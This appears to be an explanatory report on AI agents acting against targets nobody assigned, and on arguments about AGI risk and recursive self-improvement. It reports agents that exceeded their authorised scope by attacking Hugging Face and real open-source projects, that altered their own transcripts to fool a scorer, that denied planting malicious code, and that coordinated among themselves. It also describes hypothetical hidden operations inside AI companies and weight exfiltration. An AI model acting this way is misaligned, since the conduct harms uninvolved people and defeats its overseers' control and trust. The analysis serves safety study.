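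Larger models also had more similar preferences, even when they came from different companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. If so, the models picked up these preferences from that text, though nobody assigned them. For safety, the origin of the preferences may matter less than whether an agent acts on them when its instructions leave it room to do so.

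### Agents with nothing to do

Instructions constrain an agent least when they give it no task. Szeider's *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) studies agents in this position. In the subtitle, Szeider claims "evidence of spontaneous meta-cognitive patterns", which would mean that the agents began to reflect on their own thinking without being asked. But even an agent with no task has a prompt that describes its situation, and its training text contains many stories about machines left to themselves, so an agent that reflects on its own nature may be continuing a familiar kind of story.

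Researchers could get better evidence by changing the prompt, tools and stored notes to see whether the agent kept returning to the same project. If it did, they could block its usual way of working on the project and see whether it found another. They could then assign an unrelated task and see whether the agent neglected it for the project. If this happened regularly, the project would probably be a goal rather than just something the agent does when idle.

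## What happened when agents acted against targets nobody assigned?

Agents have caused much more trouble when working on a difficult task than when idle. While trying to pass security tests in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked people and organisations that no instruction had mentioned. There is little evidence so far that idle agents take up projects of their own.

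The cases differ in how much the agents decided for themselves. The table lists the goal and the target separately, along with what the system could reach and what stopped it. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models.

| Case | Who set the end | Who chose the target | Access | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign, 2025 | A state-sponsored hacking group | The group chose the organisations, and Claude chose many of the systems inside them | Standard hacking tools and the internet | Anthropic closed the accounts |
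| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, through a security test | The agents | A shared software store, which led them to the internet | Many runs ended at once, and Hugging Face later shut out the remaining agents |
| Claude Mythos 5 at AISI, July 2026 | AISI, through a security test | The agent | The open internet, with cyber safeguards off | People rejected the malicious code, and AISI ended the runs |
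| GPT-6 Astra at AISI, reported September 2026 | AISI, through a security test | The agent | A simulated internet, with cyber safeguards off | Nothing stopped the completed attacks, but they were simulated |
| Zero Energy test at AISI, reported December 2026 | AISI | AISI | A simulated company network, with safeguards off | Nothing, since the agents did what AISI had asked |

### An espionage campaign with human-chosen targets

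In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), human operators chose the targets and began each campaign by inputting one. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

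Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. An agent's share of the work is therefore a poor guide to how much it decided.

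Once inside a network, Claude chose which internal systems to target next, much as the hospital's agent would if its instructions named only a class of servers. But the operators reviewed stolen passwords and approved access to the most sensitive systems.

The group also had to trick Claude, so its members claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences and split the attack into jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude also hindered them by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work. Anthropic closed the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. This was a case of people misusing a tool, even though Claude did most of the work. Anthropic reports no case in which Claude picked an organisation to attack, though the company could see only the part of the operation that involved Claude.

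### The attack on Hugging Face

No person chose the target when agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives the agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40% of the programs, the flaw offers no way to reach the flag. They did not intend this, but it left many agents with an impossible task.

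OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test from 7 July and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they all used the same internal store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in the store, and asked for ideas there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

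The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they held back from submitting it. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the next days trying to defeat that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using one, and the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

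Hugging Face became a target because it held records of other agents' attempts at security tests. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board asked whether anyone had login details for the site. The next day, another agent found some exposed on the internet, and on 11 July the group got into the company's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in, and about 700 took part in all.

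Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100.

For 25 of the 100, the reasons included an assignment from another agent or a division of labour within the group. Most of the 700 therefore didn't choose Hugging Face in the way the first few did. They found an attack under way and looked for something useful to do. The instructions OpenAI gave each agent didn't mention Hugging Face, and gave a reader no reason to expect that the agent would receive orders from another.

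### What the agents knew and how the attack ended

Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. One noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged the same limit but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but avoided restarting or deleting the company's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). So the agents could apply a limit nobody had spelled out, but they seldom did. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling a person what was happening, and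 none of them tried.

Some agents also altered the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, and all the ones the investigators found were small tests. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely reasoned about hiding from people. This is only partly reassuring, because people investigating an incident would rely on the same records.

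Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended those runs. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also couldn't run the unreleased internal model that about 95% of the agents involved ran on. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

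They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and could read only a small part themselves. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it was one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

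OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it provided about $400,000 worth of free model use and could remove non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues admit they worried that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The evidence for the attack's scale is fairly strong, because the messages survived and the investigators traced a random sample of 100 back to the agents that wrote them. The counts of motives are much less reliable, because an AI model produced them and nobody had time to check them in detail.

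### Claude Mythos 5 and two strangers

Two weeks later, a single agent chose its own targets in a test at AISI. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to selected organisations, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated company network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of this exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

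Most of the 19 actions belong to one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so it is fairer to count runs than actions. Such actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). But The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

According to The Hacker News, the agent found its targets by searching the internet for anything connected with the exercise. It came across a software project whose name matched a word from the simulated company's theme. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's network records. Neither developer had any connection with AISI. The agent nevertheless concluded that if it planted malicious code in software that one of them maintained, an automatic update would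 carry the code into the simulated network.

This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches a victim through software the victim already trusts. The agent spent 34 hours on the attack. It offered the code to the project as an improvement, and when a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second false identity to vouch for its work. The maintainer refused the change. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within an hour.

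AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure what a capable attacker could do. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks in scope and named several systems out of scope, but didn't cover how the agents could use the wider internet. AISI says it hadn't been clear before that models trained to behave well needed instructions on that.

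An error in the task also made some runs harder, and the agents in those runs wrongly believed they could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. This resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models to overstep their limits. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

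### Did the agent think its victims were real?

The agent could have believed that the developers were characters in the exercise. AISI's first report did not settle this. In October, AISI published a review of the model's behaviour, which AISI (2026) describes as an attempt to explain why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did the technical work, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the test in simulation and also asked the model directly about its scope.

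Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. So the belief that nobody was real can't explain all its attacks, and may sometimes have been an excuse. The replications were also simulations, which leaves some doubt about how the model would act where the harm was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

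Anthropic published its own review on the same day as *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026). According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic restarted the agent from a particular point in the original run, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays. Three other models started from the same point did so in 0% to 13% of replays.

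The 83% comes from replays that each started from a history in which the agent's earlier attempts had already failed. Most fresh runs never reached such a point, so the figure is not the chance that Mythos 5 will attack strangers in a new test. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same history. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, so the models seem to differ in how often the behaviour appears.

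Less is public about several other cases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's tests, after a mistake left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. The agents may have mistaken some real systems for part of the exercise, which would make these weaker examples of agents choosing a target. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. Kumari also lists a malicious software package from Mythos 5 and mentions a similar incident involving Meta's Muse Spark. CyberScoop reports that a private security tester found its models exploiting parts of the open internet.

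### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

Real incidents show that a behaviour is possible but are a poor measure of how often it occurs. AISI therefore built a simulation in which agents could reach developers and software projects outside their task without harming anyone. It tested GPT-6 Astra there before the model's release, again with the cyber filters switched off. Help Net Security reports that Astra, in 29.2% of its runs, carried out a complete supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs. The older GPT-5.5 never did, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

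Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human employee might also have read "use your best judgement" as a yes, so the reply's wording was part of the problem. But Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. In some runs it recognised that an action was out of scope and went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

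The main weakness of the result is that Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt might attack more readily than it otherwise would. AISI concludes only that Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attempts.

OpenAI describes Astra more favourably. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* says the company used the time to isolate its systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra showed about half as much seriously misaligned behaviour as Sol, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect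 and would strongly object to.

The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* replies that it looks like OpenAI patched the problems it had already found. Less serious misbehaviour was about as common in Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. The post also cites an AISI evaluation in which Astra took malicious actions, including supply-chain attacks, up to 12% of the time when the instructions left the status of the internet unclear.

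OpenAI and AISI can both be right, because an average over ordinary jobs barely reflects rare ones. If one job in 10,000 is a hard security task, and the rate of unrequested attacks on those tasks rises from 6.3% to 29.2%, that adds only about two attacks per 100,000 jobs. An improvement in everyday coding could easily outweigh that increase in the average. The new model would then behave better for most users but be more dangerous to a stranger whose software an agent might attack.

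OpenAI later cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, according to Eastern Eye. It also fell short in accurately telling users what work it had done.

### The same skill within the rules

People often want an agent to find an unexpected route. In a later test, AISI asked models to gain control of the research systems in Zero Energy, a hardened simulated network with no planted route into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents received only this objective. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra about 43.

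The agents formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. A mistake in the network's set-up also let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI hadn't intended this but didn't treat it as misconduct, because the agents were attacking the network it had assigned. No human defenders were watching, so the test is weak evidence of how the agents would do against an alert security team.

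The agents here searched as persistently as those in the July incident, but stayed within a network AISI owned. For July's victims, the agents' access mattered at least as much as their skill. Training agents not to search this way would also remove the ability an evaluator wants to measure, but the evaluator can instead limit what they can reach. AISI announced changes to the security of its tests in October.

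### Obedient tools or a major warning?

An essay in Social Europe treats the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the agents had no goals of their own. The agents went to great lengths to complete absurd tasks, and the essay argues that agents with their own goals would have questioned the tasks or tried to escape to be free. It attributes the agents' talk of "sacrifice" to the human-like language their developers gave them, and the few refusals to chance, because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others.

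Refusals are still meaningful, because a model's refusal rate can be stable even if nobody can predict what it will do in a single run. The replays from the AISI incident suggest that refusal rates differ between models, and anyone planning safeguards needs to know them.

The sacrifices are harder to explain as simple obedience. OpenAI had given each agent its own task, yet some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail it so that other agents could learn how the scoring worked. Many of these agents believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag in a way the scorer would reject, so they were giving up less than it appears. But agents also shared discoveries that could no longer help them, and at least one described this as altruistic.

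If the agents in these incidents had a goal that no person assigned, it was most likely to help the group. This goal may have come from training, since a researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in some settings. Some agents may also have treated messages on the board as instructions. The investigators could not confirm either explanation because their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose.

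Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning. Before the investigation, she had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and wanted to steal answers. She now thinks the attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In a typical earlier case, one agent edited a test so that its work would pass. In July, hundreds of agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual agents, and they tried to cover their tracks.

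She fears that another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then draw newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company gave them more and more of its work. Writing in late August 2026, she expected that leading agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months.

"More than halfway" is a judgment that nobody has a scale to check. The July agents also fell well short of Cotra's scenario. They made little effort to hide from people, and the attack lost most of its force when many of their runs ended. Cotra agrees that they weren't trying hard to hide, but thinks they could easily have been more secretive if they had been worried about human investigators instead of an automated scorer. The altered transcripts are some evidence for this, although the examples found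 were crude.

The Social Europe essay and Cotra disagree less than they appear to, since the essay also says such systems could be catastrophic. A hidden operation could be as useful to an agent pursuing a high test score as to one pursuing its freedom, so the essay could be right about the agents' goals and Cotra right about the danger.

One way to tell whether an agent is only following its assignment or has a wider aim would be to watch what it does after passing its test. If it serves only the assigned task, it should have no reason to continue. The July attack didn't allow this observation, because the system shut down each agent once it submitted its answer. Some agents had left programs behind to send the others information about the scoring after the shutdown, when that information could no longer help the agents that wrote the programs.

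## When does more capability become a different kind of risk?

Testing models' hacking skills became dangerous because the models grew more capable. Companies had run such tests for years before the attack on Hugging Face. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was normal but that the models had changed, becoming powerful enough for a failed test to spill into real systems.

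People who expect AGI to pose a different kind of risk think that greater capability could defeat many safeguards at once, and that the first large failure might leave nobody able to correct it. Those who expect continuity think the danger will grow in ways that people can see and respond to, though some of them expect it to grow very fast.

### Capability, planning and awareness together

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a careful version of the first view in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* His argument concerns systems with three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans using a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning their model predicts with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping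 power over people.

Carlsmith argues that companies and governments will have strong reasons to build such systems. He also thinks systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but look good enough to use. If enough of them seek power on a large enough scale, people could permanently lose control of their future.

Each property is fairly harmless without the others. A chess program can plan, but it contains no information about being unplugged. A history book accurately describes how people seize power, but it can't act. A system with all three properties could work out that staying switched on or gaining money would help with its task, whatever the task is, and then act on that conclusion. So the combination can produce new behaviour even if each property improves in small steps.

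The July agents had part of this combination. They were skilled at hacking and could plan over several days, but their awareness was poor. They spent much of that time trying to defeat a check that OpenAI apparently wasn't running, and they gave little thought to the people who could stop them. Better awareness could have made them safer or more dangerous. They could have submitted their answers and finished if they had known there was no check, but they could also have hidden if they had understood how OpenAI's staff might notice them.

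Carlsmith's claim that safe systems would be much harder to build is the least certain part of his argument. When Anthropic replayed the AISI incident with several models, Claude Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the others. The difference suggests that developers can affect this behaviour, though it doesn't show that they know how to remove it.

### When a system looks for gaps in its safeguards

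A safeguard's record may be a poor guide to how well it will restrain a system that is trying to get past it. Suppose a bicycle lock has four dials, each with ten digits. A child who plays with the dials at random has a one in 10,000 chance of opening it on each try, so the lock may stay shut for a year. A thief who can feel a faint click when a dial reaches the right digit needs at most 40 tries, ten for each dial, so the child's year of failure is almost no evidence that the lock would stop the thief.

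An agent that has a goal, notices what is blocking it and learns from each attempt poses a different kind of risk from a chatbot that occasionally produces a forbidden answer by mistake. The isolation OpenAI had set up in July might have contained thousands of unrelated mistakes, but it failed once the agents could build on each other's discoveries.

Failure rates can also change from one model to the next. In AISI's simulated internet, GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, so an estimate for Astra based on Sol's rate would have been far too low.

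This is a good argument against relying on failure rates from ordinary use, but a weaker one against testing in general. The bicycle's owner could ask a locksmith to attack the lock, then buy a lock that doesn't click. Security engineers routinely test systems by attacking them, and the results help predict what a real attacker could do. Such a test becomes unreliable if the AI is better than the testers at finding gaps, or if it can recognise the test and hold back.

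For safeguards, the risk changes in kind when they must resist an agent that works against them, rather than only prevent accidents. Developers already face this problem with agents that fall well short of most definitions of AGI. Its seriousness depends on how skilled the agent is compared with the people and programs that guard it.

### A first failure that people can't undo

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers can try out their methods on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but the same methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. If they fail, nobody will be able to try again.

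Soares had earlier given a reason to expect the methods to fail at that point, in a scenario he called the "sharp left turn". A system's abilities might start to generalise to many new fields at about the same time, while the good behaviour it had learned in familiar training situations did not. He compared this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and the resulting intelligence also proved useful for building rockets. But people invented contraception, because they had never adopted the aim of leaving as many descendants as possible.

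Showing that a system is safe enough takes more evidence when its failures would be irreversible. If a system passes 100 independent trials, its failure rate could still be 3%, because a system with that rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time. A delivery company could accept losing 3% of its parcels and improve its service after each loss, but 3% is an enormous risk when a single failure would be permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likewise distinguishes between catastrophes, which might affect a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and existential disasters, which nobody can learn from.

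The attack on Hugging Face could be stopped partly because the agents were running on OpenAI's computers. Their actions reached the internet, but their weights never left those computers, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out. If an agent copied its weights to machines in several countries, the developer could no longer stop it by ending its runs. Skill at copying weights might improve gradually, but a copy outside the developer's control either exists or doesn't. So the point where mistakes become hard to undo depends on what the system can reach as well as on its intelligence.

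There is little sign so far of a sharp left turn. Abilities have improved unevenly, and METR found models weaker wherever work called for judgment. The evidence on good behaviour is more worrying. A few of the July agents respected limits that nobody had stated, but most either recognised such limits and carried on anyway or never considered them. This is an ordinary failure to generalise, and it happened at a level of ability where people could still stop the agents and study what they had done.

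### Can current models provide evidence about AGI?

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a post from late 2023, draws the most extreme conclusion from the idea of a difference in kind. It accepts that language models are safe, and even claims that developers could scale them up a thousandfold without producing an agent that plots against people. But it takes this as evidence that language models can never become AGI. The post holds that humans are generally capable partly because they can plot in private, weighing possible actions by their effects on the world. On this view, studying a system without that ability would reveal as little about AGI as studying a gorilla's brain reveals about how to win an ethics debate.

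The post also describes how a disaster could happen. Researchers establish that one kind of system is safe, then change its design to overcome some limitation without noticing that their safety argument depended on that limitation. They still think of the new system as a language model with a small adjustment, and they aren't looking for the plotting it can now do.

Later events partly matched this story. Developers began training models to reason at length and work as agents, and most people went on calling the results language models. By July 2026, hundreds of these systems were cooperating to fool a scorer. But they did much of their planning in written reasoning and messages, which the investigators could read. One commenter on the post had already suggested that an agent might do most of the research humans do while still needing to write down any complicated plan, which would rule out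 many forms of hidden plotting. The commenter put the chance at about 15%, and another thought it was much higher.

Evidence against the post's argument is also hard to find. If a system behaves well because it can't plot, the author doesn't count it as AGI, so its good behavior can't weaken the argument. The author later admitted that the title might have overstated the case, but largely stood by it.

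Ordinary chatbots haven't tried to seize power, but that is weak evidence about what stronger agents will do. Experiments that give current agents a reason and an opportunity to misbehave provide better evidence. The incidents of 2026 also gave researchers evidence on questions about cooperation and concealment that arguments alone had not settled.

### Risk that grows by degrees

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* explains how danger could grow steeply without a sudden change in the system. More capable models can do more reasoning that people can't read, so they are more likely to deceive their developers and work against them undetected. People will also use them more and give them more access, because doing so will be productive. Taking power from people is difficult, so a more capable system would be more likely to succeed if it tried.

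The risk is roughly the chance of a hidden conflict multiplied by the number of opportunities to act on it and the chance of success. If all three doubled, the risk would grow about eightfold.

Redwood Research's post gives guesses, which it calls very uncertain, about the risk from AI that speeds up AI research when its developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. The risk would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover if the AI made this research three times as fast, a 5% chance if ten times as fast, and a 25% chance if the AI was only just able to automate the research completely. On these guesses, someone can believe in continuity and still expect the danger to grow 20-fold while the speed of research grows about threefold.

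Redwood's post has different practical implications from the "nearly no data" post. It predicts that AI will be obviously powerful before most of the danger arrives, which would make it easier to persuade people to take precautions. It also predicts much less danger if models keep reasoning in text that people can follow.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a general argument for expecting gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world a great deal. The change Christiano called "slow" would still be extremely fast, since he expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

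People who expect a sudden change often reply that humans became far more powerful than chimpanzees after relatively little evolutionary change. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to develop technology, so a large gain in that ability could appear as a side effect of a small change. AI companies look for useful abilities directly, so they are more likely to find and sell intermediate versions.

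His argument is weaker if companies keep their best systems to themselves. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model, which Hugging Face could not have studied beforehand. A company might see its models improve steadily over a year while everyone else sees only a large jump at the end.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) draw a much less alarming conclusion from continuity. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but object to treating it as something like a new species. They intend their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

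Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains that new abilities affect society only after several slow steps. Companies have to turn them into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws often have to change. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. Narayanan and Kapoor think these steps would still be slow even if AI could improve itself, because a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system.

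Their safety argument is separate, and they say a reader could accept either argument without the other. They argue that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that this requires no scientific breakthrough. Since nobody can foresee every harm, they want institutions that can adapt quickly. They also make testable predictions, including that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

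The attack on Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI causes harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, because the attack began in a test before OpenAI had released the main model involved. They could count internal testing as deployment, but then slow adoption offers much less protection, because a developer can connect its own agent to a network in an afternoon, even though a hospital may take years to approve one.

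The way the attack ended is better evidence for them. Ending many of the runs and locking out the remaining agents stopped it without changing the agents' goals. But OpenAI had already tried and failed to isolate the agents, so control seems harder in practice than the guide suggests.

### How smooth growth can cross a threshold

Continuity doesn't guarantee that a little more of something will have only a little more effect. Suppose one improvement in AI helps researchers to make r further improvements of the same size, each of which helps them to make another r, and so on. The total, including the original improvement, is

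1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. When r reaches 1, each round adds at least as much as the one before, and the total has no limit. The table counts the original improvement as the first round.

| r | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
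| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 39.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 1,164 | No limit |

Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the eventual total only from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 removes the limit altogether. Epidemics behave the same way. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, one case leads to about ten in all, but if each infects 1.1, the disease can spread through a whole population.

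The difference is hard to see in the early rounds. After three rounds, the totals for 0.9 and 1.1 are 2.7 and 3.3, which would be hard to tell apart in real data. Using a more detailed model, Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, likewise finds that AI development can cross the threshold before anyone sees it speed up. He also finds that it can be very fast below the threshold because a company has hired more people or bought more computers.

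In Burtsev's model, the quantity that plays the part of r is

R = χa / σ

where a is the gain in research productivity from better AI, χ is the share of that gain that survives checking, testing and use in the next model, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. Suppose a step forward in AI could raise research productivity by 12%, three-quarters of the gain survives, and the next step is 10% harder. R is then 9/10, or 0.9. If the company checks its AI's work more efficiently, so that nine-tenths of the gain survives, R rises to 1.08. A company could therefore cross the threshold by improving its office procedures, with the same model as before.

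Several companies could also cross the threshold together. If each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own work and another 0.4 from the other's improvements, the combined R is 1.1. Neither company would detect the self-amplifying growth by looking only at its own research.

### Has AI research reached the threshold?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. Researchers now often call this recursive self-improvement, but as METR (2026) points out, they mean different things by it. Some count any contribution AI makes to better AI, while others use the term only if growth becomes faster than exponential or continues without people.

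Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a narrower question. They want to know when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers, the computing power and other outside resources stayed fixed. They describe each link in the loop with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. In their simplest calculation, the strength of the loop is

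r = (return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability)

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation is needed to train a model to a given level. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For r to equal 1, each additional point would have to make research about 15% more productive, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15.

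Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct data on that last effect, so they estimate it roughly from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose benefit to engineers was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. This gives an r of roughly 0.59 and an eventual total of 2.4, so the loop would amplify progress but not sustain it.

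The estimate is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overstated the benefit, and faster engineers don't speed up research to the same extent, because experiments also need computers. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the effect may be growing. At 12% per point, the eventual total would be 4.5, and at 14%, about 11.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. If that is right and their other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and 9% is already above it. An estimate of 2.5-fold growth for the largest models raises the threshold to about 18%. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet strong enough is a reasonable best guess, but small changes in uncertain numbers could reverse it. Two of them say in METR's note that they can't rule out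 a long and rapid acceleration.

Other evidence suggests that AI's contribution is increasing. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Both figures measure AI use, and a company could spend a lot on agents that contribute little.

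### What the simple model leaves out

The formula assumes that every round of improvement works like the last. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a feedback loop alone does not determine how fast anything grows. Researchers may use up the easy improvements, which would lower r again after it had passed 1. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to speed up training, offers some support for this comparison. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, while the agents METR tested sped it up by only about another 1%.

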